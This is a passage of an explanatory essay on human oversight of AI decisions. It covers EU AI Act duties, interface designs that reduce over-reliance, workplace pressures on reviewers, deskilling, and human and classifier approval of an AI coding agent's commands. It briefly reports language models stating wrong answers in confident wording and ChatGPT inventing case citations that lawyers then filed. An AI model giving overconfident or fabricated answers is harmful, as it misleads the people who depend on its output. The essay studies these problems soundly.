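The lawmakers cited late technical standards as one of the main reasons for the delay. A harmonised standard is a specification that European standards bodies write to accompany a law. If a provider follows one that the EU has officially published, regulators presume that the provider complies with the matching legal requirement. A standard on human oversight could therefore settle what "correctly interpret" means for most providers in practice.

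Such a standard could easily focus mostly on features, because it is simple to check whether a screen has a stop button, a confidence level or a warning. Checking whether ordinary caseworkers understand the screen means testing it with some of them, which is slower and might produce unwelcome results.

The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include all the high-risk duties described here. It sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on fitting the Act together with product safety law, but the amendment gives no date for the guidelines on oversight. The Commission has already adopted guidelines on the separate duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI, according to its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*.

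Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guide to Article 14 called *Human oversight guideline*. It may help a provider prepare, but following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would.

### Turning Article 14 into questions

In the meantime, researchers have been trying to turn the Act's general wording into something developers can use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents guiding questions based on Articles 9 to 15, developed with a bank's software and compliance teams. The questions are meant to help a provider gather evidence that it complies, and to make its developers think about whether the design is adequate.

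Their example is a recruitment system built on another company's language model. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into lists of numbers, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A recruiter takes the final decision. The score may be a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

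If the list for a job were (3, 4) and the list for an applicant were (0, 5), the similarity would be 20/25, or 0.80. Real lists are much longer, but the calculation is the same. A score of 0.80 means that the model represents the two documents in a fairly similar way. A recruiter could easily misread it as "80% suitable" or "80% likely to do well". An applicant whose CV copied phrases from the advert might score higher without being any better at the job.

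To explain the score properly, the provider of the recruitment system would have to know how the language model represents CVs, which the company that made the model may keep secret. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider is still responsible for complying with the Act. A provider that can't get this information can't pass it on to the employer, who may then struggle to oversee the system. The researchers also say that meeting the technical requirements is only a first level of compliance, because the rest depends on how an organisation uses the system. They leave empirical testing of their questions to future work.

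The same approach would work for the benefits office. An invented set of questions under Article 14(4) might look like this:

| Overseers must be able to | Question for the provider | Question for the office |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limitations | Does the manual give separate error rates for people who have recently moved? | Can the caseworker name a kind of claim on which the label is unreliable? |
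| Remain aware of automation bias | Did the provider test whether users follow wrong labels? | Do caseworkers here follow wrong labels? |
| Interpret the output correctly | Do the instructions explain what 82 measures and how to use the local fraud rate? | What does the caseworker say when someone asks her what 82 means? |
| Disregard or reverse an output | Can a user pay a flagged claim without extra steps? | Has anyone done so, and how did her manager react? |
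| Stop the system safely | Does stopping the software also release payments that it has put on hold? | Does the caseworker know who may stop it? |

The provider can answer its questions from design documents and tests before it sells the software, while the office can answer its own only by watching its staff or asking them. The Act clearly makes someone responsible for the provider's answers. It is much less clear about whether the office has to ask its questions at all, although an office that never asked them would find it hard to show that its overseers were competent.

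### Reviewability in American medical software

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians recommendations about patients. Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, the regulatory status of such software depends partly on whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

In the EU, a system's use determines whether it is high-risk, and the provider of a high-risk system must make its output interpretable. Under the FDA's approach, whether independent review is possible helps determine how the law treats the product. Developers therefore can't know which rules apply until they have considered what the clinician will be able to check, so they have to do this when making their earliest design decisions.

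But people who can review the basis for a recommendation may still review it badly. The physicians in the skin disease study could read the passages the language model cited, yet they often gave up a correct answer when they thought those passages supported a wrong one.

### What these duties leave out

Many AI systems that influence decisions about people aren't high-risk under the Act. If a system on the high-risk list meets certain conditions, its provider can also conclude that it doesn't pose a significant risk. The provider then has to document its assessment, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system, but Articles 13 and 14 don't apply.

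Other duties may apply instead. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. These measures help people learn where a text or image came from, but don't help them work out what the text means for the case in front of them.

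Suppose the caseworker pastes the man's file into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a summary. She knows that she is using AI, and her office has to support her AI literacy, but nobody has to tell her how often such summaries leave out a court letter. If the office also used the chatbot to recommend suspensions, the office might turn the chatbot into a high-risk system and become its provider under Article 25. The chatbot's developer would then normally have to tell the office about known limitations and failures. But the amended article removes that duty if the developer has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. An office that ignored this restriction would take on the provider's duties without a right to the information it needed to meet them.

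Articles 13, 14 and 26 do little for the man himself, because they cover what providers give deployers and how deployers staff their oversight. Article 86 gives people in his position a right to an explanation from the deployer.

Even where every duty applies, the person using an interpretable output may not interpret it. Suppose the provider has explained the score clearly, tested the screen with real caseworkers and made the "pay" button as easy to press as the "stop" button. The office has trained its caseworker, who can correctly explain what 82 means. On a busy afternoon she sees the red label, assumes the worst and stops the payment without opening the file. The provider has probably met its duties under Articles 13 and 14, and the office may well have met its duty to choose a competent overseer. A court could still find under Article 22 of the GDPR that nobody had really reviewed the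 decision. That finding would depend on what she did with the file, which the AI Act's interpretability duties leave largely to her and her employer.

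## Interface designs that help people question an output

The caseworker's screen made it easy for her to stop a payment without opening the file. Designers have proposed several changes to such screens, and researchers have tested most of them on people working with AI advice.

### Explaining the output

The simplest change is to show the software's reasons. The screen might read "82, because the claimant moved twice in a year and changed bank account last month". The caseworker could compare these reasons with the file and reject the flag if they were poor.

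Early experiments seemed to support this, but the AI in them was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In one experiment, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with AI help, while the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood it.

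Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. They made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

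Experiments with language models have partly confirmed this. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites one in which explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such increase. They asked 208 online participants to assess eight factual claims each, and showed them a language model's true-or-false verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

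Participants used a wrong verdict 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither explanation. These differences weren't statistically significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations did no harm because participants could also open the documents behind each verdict. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because every group had the documents.

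### Stating uncertainty

A screen can also show how sure the software is, as a percentage or in words such as "I'm not sure, but". This should help a reviewer decide which outputs to examine closely. Language models' wording often obscures how sure they are. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), readers take a plain statement as a confident one, and the people who rate models' answers often prefer confident wording whether or not the answer is correct.

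*PaperTrail* cites laboratory studies in which signs of uncertainty reduced over-reliance or helped people catch errors. In another study, marking the words a model was unsure of also reduced over-reliance, but it often slowed people down. It didn't reliably help them tell good answers from bad ones, so they may have become warier of all answers.

In the fact-checking experiment, the model's confidence percentage influenced participants even though it contained no useful information. They used the model's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low, but Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the model was right half the time at both levels. Participants had no way of knowing this, and neither would a caseworker unless her office had compared the software's stated confidence with the outcomes of past claims.

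*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures the danger of confident wording as a product:

$$\text{overreliance risk}=P(\text{person relies}\mid\text{confident wording})\times P(\text{answer wrong}\mid\text{confident wording})$$

If caseworkers acted on 80% of the summaries containing words like "clearly", and 10% of those summaries were wrong, the risk would be 8%. A provider could reduce this risk by making the model use such words less often when it is wrong. The study used trivia questions in several languages and found the highest risk in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times the English figure. Wording tested in one language may therefore be less safe in another.

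### Linking to the evidence

Reviewers can check each statement themselves if it links to its source passage. *PaperTrail* cites evidence that verifiable sources reduce reliance on a language model's wrong answers and support reliance on its right ones. But the mere presence of a source can also mislead people, and it seems to have misled the physicians who gave up correct answers about skin disease.

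People often don't open the links. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people opened them. In their own experiment, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. It probably helped that the documents appeared in the same window after one click. Participants also had up to five minutes for each claim and no other work to do, so the figures might be much lower in a busy office.

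People seem to check less of the evidence when they are given an explanation. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. If an office adds a well-written summary to its flags, its staff may read fewer files.

The question on the screen can also affect whether people examine the evidence or the AI's output. Warren and colleagues first asked a few people to decide whether each claim was true, and they read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its prediction. A benefits office would probably want to make the opposite change, asking "Is this household entitled to its payment?" instead of "Do you accept this flag?" so that the caseworker focuses on the file rather than the software.

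Links also don't ensure that people judge a source well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants decided that a document was reliable because it contained statistics.

### Asking for the person's own judgment first

With this design, the caseworker reads the file and records her view before she sees the software's flag. She can then change her mind. The software's answer can't anchor her first one, and any disagreement between them is a reason to look at the file again.

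In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its advice immediately, while others had to decide first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

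These three designs together reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also did more for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so an office can't assume they would help its least interested reviewers.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice gives limited protection against deferring to it wrongly. The physicians in the skin disease study and the pathology experts who estimated tumour cells all did this, and some still abandoned correct answers. They might have done worse if they had seen the advice immediately. Answering first can also make people stubborn, and the physicians often kept a wrong answer when the model was right.

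The main drawback is the time this takes. If the caseworker has to decide every case before she sees the flag, the software can catch some of her mistakes but doesn't save her any work.

### Delays and questions that force reflection

A delay is easy to build, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer uses the time to question the output. In the benefits office, a 30-second wait on each of the 670 flagged claims would take about five and a half hours in total, whether or not she examined the claims.

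A question at least directs a person's attention to something. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people doing writing tasks. A language model had produced a plan and a draft for each of five tasks, and the researchers had planted an error in three of the plans. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. Another group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

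Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but after they corrected for multiple comparisons, neither question did significantly better than the "Proceed" button. The assumptions question did still do better than the "what if" question, although participants found the "what if" question more helpful.

The raw and adjusted results also conflict. In the raw results, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the same group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (an odds ratio of 0.45). The order of all four groups is reversed in the model, and the tasks with planted errors appear easier instead of harder. It looks as if someone coded the outcome backwards in one of the analyses. If the mistake is in the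 adjusted one, the assumptions question may work better than the corrected comparisons suggest. Until someone settles this, an office has little reason to make its staff answer such questions hundreds of times.

### Showing several readings

The screen could also replace "possible fraud" with two labelled interpretations, such as "moves meant to hide something" and "a household that has split up". This should stop the caseworker from settling on the first one she sees. Direct tests of the idea are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from quite different tasks.

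Before their main study, Bansal and colleagues ran a pilot with beer reviews. One group saw highlights only on the words that supported the AI's answer, while another also saw the words that supported the opposite answer. Two-sided highlights led to less over-reliance, but people were more accurate overall with one-sided ones. In the main study, the researchers showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, but that didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

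*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes software that asks users questions to work out which of several possible programs they want. Eighteen computer science students answered more accurately when they chose between options than when they worked with examples of inputs and outputs, and took about as long. This is encouraging evidence that people can read labelled options easily. But the students could check each option against a task they already understood, whereas the caseworker doesn't know whether the man cheated.

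Showing two readings can also create a false balance. If the evidence of fraud is overwhelming, giving an innocent explanation equal space makes it look more likely than it is. Both readings may also be wrong about why the man moved if the software never read the court letter about the divorce.

### Razeghi's patterns for language models

Razeghi derives design patterns from his account of outputs as candidate readings. One is to show several readings side by side. His example is a tool that interprets a Shakespeare sonnet as a love poem, as a text about power and gender, and as a text with no fixed meaning. Each reading should begin with the assumptions it depends on.

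Another pattern is a declared frame, a written statement of the sources, scope and values that govern the system's answers. Razeghi calls it an artificial horizon. The system must work within the frame, users must be able to see it, and a log must record who changes it and when. A legal assistant might show the jurisdiction, the period of case law and the approach to interpreting statutes at the top of the screen. Razeghi thinks a frame does harm if the system hides it, presents it as neutral or makes it hard to try another.

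His third pattern is counter-questions. When an answer depends on something the user hasn't specified, such as the time period, the system should ask about it. In the benefits office, it might ask whether the whole household moved or only the claimant. The system should also list the ambiguities and assumptions in its own draft.

Razeghi's paper reports no user tests of these patterns. The declared frame seems the safest to adopt, because it gives readers facts about the system that they couldn't otherwise get. Self-commentary is riskier because it is another kind of explanation, and readers may take it as proof that the system has already checked its work. Razeghi recognises a version of this problem, which he calls false transparency, in which a system gives long rationales that nobody can use to test its assumptions.

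### Screens that reviewers designed themselves

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops in which experienced graders were asked what they wanted. Each workshop had three participants, who had graded in psychology or computer science. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Most began by grading every answer again, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

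The four groups then designed screens on paper, and all of them added ways to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on those that most needed a person. Some wanted to start where the AI was least confident, and others with students who had narrowly failed. Several groups wanted the screen to highlight the parts of an answer that had decided the mark. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark, because they wanted to oversee the system rather than slip back into grading. One group gave the AI a human-like character, which the researchers warn could increase bias.

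Nobody tested these designs, and a benefits office couldn't copy all of them. Leaving out the accept button makes sense for someone who monitors a grading system as a whole. But under the ICO's draft guidance, a person should review every decision that an organisation wants to count as human. Sorting by confidence also puts the AI's confident mistakes last.

### A new screen for the benefits office

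The table sets out one way to redesign the flag screen using this evidence.

| Old screen | New screen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flag appears as soon as the file opens | The documents appear first, with the question "Does anything here need explaining?" The flag appears after she answers | The label can't anchor her first view |
| "Possible fraud, 82" in red | "Look here first. About 27 in 100 flagged claims in this office are fraudulent", in black | She sees the flag's purpose and a figure she can use, without an accusation |
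| No reasons | "Based on two changes of address and a new bank account", with links that open beside the flag | She can check the facts, and knows not to count them a second time as her own evidence |
| Nothing about the rest of the file | "The software did not read the court letter or the tenancy agreement" | She knows where to find evidence the software lacked |
| One implied reading | Two readings, each with the document that would support it | She has an innocent explanation to test as well as a guilty one |
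| No information about the software's limits | "Compares claims with this office's past fraud investigations. Does not know why people move" | This is Razeghi's declared frame, in two sentences |
| A large "Stop" button | "Pay", "Ask for papers" and "Stop" at the same size, with a one-line reason for each | Disagreeing with the software takes no more effort than agreeing |

Hiding the flag won't achieve much if every file in her queue has one. The office would have to mix in some unflagged claims, as the DWP does with its control group, and pay for the time she spends on them.

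The new screen has no compulsory delay and no written case for fraud. It also leaves out the score of 82, which she could easily mistake for a probability. Asking whether anything needs explaining takes less time than asking for a full decision, but protects less against anchoring.

If each file took six minutes on the new screen, the 670 flagged claims would take 67 hours, compared with about 22 hours at two minutes each. The office shouldn't assume the extra time is worthwhile. There is some evidence for the individual parts of the screen, mostly from online volunteers, but nobody has tested the combination. The two readings are the weakest part, and the office could try the screen with and without them on old claims whose outcomes it knows.

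### When checking takes less effort than starting again

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easy to check. This helps explain the mixed results. An explanation can help a reviewer check an output only if checking with it takes less time than doing the task from scratch. Otherwise, a conscientious reviewer may as well ignore the output and do the task herself. A hurried reviewer will neither check the output nor do the task, and will judge the explanation by how convincing it sounds.

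The graders in the workshops had no such shortcut, and one complained, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything". But the fact-checkers could open two documents in the same window. The discrepancy flag that Chohlas-Wood imagines for food benefits would also pass this test, if his assumed checking times are right.

A cheap check must also seem worth doing. Suppose $q$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking reveals the mistake, and $L$ is the amount of work the reviewer would willingly do to avoid it. Checking is worthwhile if

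$$V<q\,d\,L$$

If a reviewer would spend two hours to avoid one mistake, and checking catches half of all mistakes, then a check is worth up to six minutes when one output in ten is wrong. If the provider improves the software so that only one in a hundred is wrong, a check is worth up to 36 seconds. A one-minute check is then no longer worthwhile, even though each remaining mistake does just as much harm. Improving the software can therefore make careful review harder to justify unless the interface also makes checking faster.

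This argument concerns a reviewer deciding a single case. An explanation that takes an hour to check could still be useful to an auditor looking for a pattern of errors, or to a claimant preparing an appeal.

Explanations make false statements easy to detect but help much less with omissions. The caseworker can confirm in a minute that the man moved twice, but she can't tell from that whether he cheated. To find out whether anything in the file explains the moves, she has to read the file, which is most of the original task. A list of documents that the software didn't read makes some omissions easier to find, because she can go straight to the court letter. If the man had never sent the letter, no interface could have listed it, and she would have had to ask him why he moved.

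## Time, authority and training in organisations that use AI

Whether the caseworker phones the man to ask why he moved depends largely on her employer. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues, oversight is a problem of organisational design first and of interfaces second.

Suppose the benefits office has fallen behind, and her manager gives her 400 flags to clear in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each flag if she never takes a break. If she spends 15 minutes on the man's file, she still has about 70 seconds for each of the other 399. But if 20 files need the same care, they take five hours and leave her about 28 seconds for each of the remaining 380.

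If she needs $s$ minutes to read each file, and a share $r$ of files need another $t$ minutes of enquiries, the most she can review in a 480-minute day is

$$n=\frac{480}{s+rt}$$

If a caseworker spends two minutes reading each file and makes a ten-minute telephone call for half of them, they can review 68 files in eight hours. The office would need six caseworkers to review 400 flags in that time. It could instead shorten the queue without hiring anyone by raising the score at which the software flags a claim, but more fraudulent claims would then go through without anyone checking them.

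### Acting on a doubt

With enough time, a caseworker may notice that a flag looks wrong. She also needs to be able to act on her doubt, which her workplace may discourage even when the rules allow it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an algorithm used in Poland between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers at job centres could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

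Targets can have the same effect without any ban. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, many employees responsible for checking the notices processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy. The scheme matched data by fixed rules, so this problem can arise without sophisticated AI.

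Fear of blame is harder to see, but a small calculation shows how it can distort a decision. Let $B$ be the cost to the caseworker personally if she pays a flagged claim that proves fraudulent, and $b$ the cost to her if she stops an honest one. If she thought only of herself, she would stop the payment when

$$pB>(1-p)b$$

where $p$ is again the probability of fraud. At 27%, she stops the payment if $B$ is more than 2.7 times $b$. Once she has read the court letter and $p$ has fallen to 4%, she still stops it if $B$ is more than 24 times $b$. That is quite possible, because $b$ may be close to zero. A fraudulent claim that she paid comes back with her name on it, while a family that loses its rent money may complain to another department or to nobody.

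This calculation leaves out the harm to the family, which affects her decision only if she cares about it more than about her own position. Her manager could change both numbers with fairly little effort, by accepting reasoned overrides even when they turn out badly and by telling her when a household she cut off wins its appeal.

Colleagues' habits also affect how long a reviewer spends on each flag. If she clears 68 flags a day and her colleagues each clear 400, she looks slow, and nobody sees how good their decisions are. A new recruit who sits beside them will learn that reviewing a flag takes about a minute.

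### Twelve assumptions about human overseers

The EDPS uses cases like these in its September 2025 paper to reject 12 common assumptions about human oversight:

- Two concern the technology. They are that a system will work under the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case.
- Seven concern how people and systems work together. They are that automation doesn't influence human judgment, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that reviewers have the authority to decide, that people and machines do better together, that reviewers have a working way to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.
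- Three concern the reviewers. They are that reviewers know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they have fitting intentions.

The assumption about unusual cases is especially risky for the benefits office. The EDPS thinks a welfare system should identify files that don't fit its criteria, such as those with conflicting income records, and pass them to a person. But the fraud software has no category for a marriage that has ended, so it can't flag the man's case as unusual. It processes his file like any other and gives him a score of 82.

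Judges in the Basque Country received scores from a tool that assesses the risk of severe violence by a partner, but reportedly lacked the training to interpret them. The tool was originally for police officers, and judges were unsure how a score should affect their decisions.

The EDPS treats Robodebt as a failure of intentions, which seems a little unfair to the staff because, by the EDPS's own account, management had told them to put speed first. Ethics training would not have helped them much while the targets stayed the same.

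The EDPS paper's recommendations begin with working conditions, including stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours. Reviewers should have enough time and be able to override a system without fearing open or unspoken consequences. Training should cover what the system can and can't do, a sample of cases it got wrong, and whether to watch more carefully for false alarms or missed cases. The EDPS also recommends interpretable systems where possible, clear screens, outside audits and a second reader for critical decisions.

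An audit should examine how people work with the system as well as its accuracy. One audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor rightly treats this rate as a reason to ask questions rather than proof of blind trust.

For high-volume work, it suggests that people could review a sample of outputs, and check more of them where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling usually finds a mistake after the harm has happened.

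The EDPS doesn't say how much time is enough, and it says its paper offers no legal interpretation. A manager who gave staff 72 seconds per file could read the paper and still claim that this was sufficient. Article 26 of the AI Act will require "necessary support" for overseers, but it doesn't specify an amount of time either.

### Professionals who knew the AI discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that they knew to be biased. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

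The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models to predict who would perform well. A "generic" model, whose inputs included gender and nationality, strongly favoured men, while a "fair" model left out both inputs.

In the summer of 2023, each professional chose which person to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of the people they chose had performed. There were 460 participants with no AI, 474 with the fair version and 477 with the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which version they had and whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

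The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI.

The advice still influenced them. Without AI, they slightly favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while with the generic AI they favoured men and their choices also shifted against Italians. The professionals' own stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups, so having an AI neither restrained nor strengthened their prejudices.

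The finding that professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness comes from interviews and workshops held with 13 volunteers after this experiment. The volunteers saw their job as representing their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. The experiment is often cited for this finding but didn't measure it, and its participants had no employer in the experiment, only a payment for picking well. Both the EDPS and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) report the finding beside the results for some 1,400 professionals without giving the number of volunteers.

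Thirteen interviews are weak evidence of how common this attitude is, but the attitude fits what happened in Poland and Australia. The volunteers also asked for more guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been good. A benefits office could give its staff both that guidance and feedback on their decisions.

The main experiment also gives a reason for caution about overrides, since caseworkers who are free to depart from the software can favour people like themselves. Offices that protect this freedom should therefore check which groups benefit from overrides.

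### Losing the ability to check

A reviewer may have enough time and authority but gradually lose the skill she needs. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install automatic systems because they outperform the operator, then ask the same operator to check that the systems are working.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of skill loss among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

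That is a drop of about a fifth in a few months among experienced doctors. But the study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention when the AI was off.

People who start with AI may never learn the skill. In a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The quiz came soon after a short task, so the long-term effect is unknown.

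An experienced caseworker in the benefits office might stop noticing signs that the software doesn't flag, and a new one might never learn to notice them. Giving each caseworker some files without flags every week would keep them in practice and show whether their unaided judgment was getting worse. I don't know of good evidence on how many files that would take.

### Approving what AI agents propose

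Programmers now make approval decisions far more often than most caseworkers do. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. Under its original default setting, users had to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

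Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, a software company's blog, reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

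Anthropic published its figures while announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval by default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The figures in Hyrax's account also don't include how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, a drop from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

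Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. People may find it easier to judge one plan than a long series of small steps, though they may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving the agent's actions (being "in the loop") to monitoring it and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"), which may be a sensible use of limited attention. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users give it more freedom as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt it more often.

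The benefits office can't copy them completely, because a programmer can often undo a bad change and see the result firsthand. The caseworker also can't approve a single plan for all 400 flags, since each concerns a different household. But she probably reads the three-hundredth flag less carefully than the third, so the office could at least shuffle the queue so that the same kinds of claimant don't always come last.

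### Records that nobody can read

Suppose the man appeals two years later. The caseworker has left, and the office has replaced its software. His file contains the entry "82, R4, stopped, PW". The office saved everything it meant to, but nobody remembers what R4 meant or whether PW stands for a reason or a person.

Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, names this kind of failure after the knotted cords that the Inca used to keep records. Many cords survive, but the community that knew how to read them doesn't. He distinguishes three situations that call for different responses:

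- Evidence is missing when the office knows what it lacks, such as the court letter. It should try to recover the letter or be less confident in its conclusion.
- Evidence is ambiguous when the record exists but its meaning is disputed. The log may show that the caseworker opened the letter, but not whether it affected her decision. The office should review the case and let people contest its interpretation.
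- Evidence is structurally unreadable when nobody can tell which records belong to the same decision, or what further fact would settle the matter. Tallam thinks an organisation should block or restrict consequential actions that would leave this kind of record.

On his account, a later reader should be able to find out, without asking anyone who was there, which decision was made, who requested it, on whose authority, within what limits, on what evidence, with which version of the system, and with what result. The record of evidence should distinguish between what the system used, what it could have used but didn't, and what it had no access to.

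Tallam's argument is conceptual, and he presents no data. He developed it for systems that combine several models, tools and people, but a short code in a benefits file can become unreadable in the same way. An office could test its records by asking someone from another office to explain the decision in an old file. If that person can't, a tribunal probably won't be able to either.

### Outputs whose purpose nobody has settled

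People in an organisation can also disagree about what an output means, even when everyone involved still works there. The director of a benefits office may have bought the software to decide which files to read first, while the fraud team treats its flags as accusations and the finance department counts every stopped payment as money saved. A caseworker who pays a flagged claim then can't tell whether she has done her job properly.

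In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) use "operational meaning" for an organisation's working idea of what a system is for, how its outputs should count and when it is acceptable to rely on them. This idea can change as people use the system. For example, a tool that management calls advisory may gradually determine which facts staff notice and how they write up their reasons.

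In one simulation, a language model played four kinds of employee at a lender, from a senior executive to the person in charge of the system, and applied a well-known American framework for managing AI risk to difficult cases. Another language model call scored the 120 responses. All 30 of the executive's responses strongly connected the problem to someone with authority to fix it, compared with 6 of 30 from the middle manager and 3 of 30 from the person in charge of the system.

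The pattern is believable, since people who work closest to a system often see problems they can't fix. But the simulation shows how a language model describes organisations, not how they behave. It also doesn't test what happens when a system's purpose is unsettled, because the prompts told every simulated employee what the system was for. All 120 responses got full marks for understanding that purpose.

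The simulation did vary the kind of system, and the framework fitted a scoring model in all 60 responses but a writing assistant for loan officers in only 33 of 60. This suggests that the purpose of a fraud score may be easier to settle than the purpose of a written summary, and that an office that adds summaries will also have to ask what staff use those for.

The simplest remedy is for the director to issue a one-sentence rule that also binds the fraud team and finance department, such as "A flag determines which file you open first and is never a reason to stop a payment." The performance figures would have to be consistent with this rule.

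### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Some reviewers have duties that don't come from their employer. A lawyer who signs a court document answers to the court for the document's contents, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented, and stood by those cases after the court questioned whether they existed. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided fines weren't deterring people. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, including some who had not used ChatGPT but had put their names to its citations, and removed them from the case. She didn't sanction their firm, which had taken reasonable precautions.

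In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with two cases where lawyers had cited legal authorities that did not exist. It referred lawyers to their regulators, but also said that guidance alone wasn't enough and that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures.

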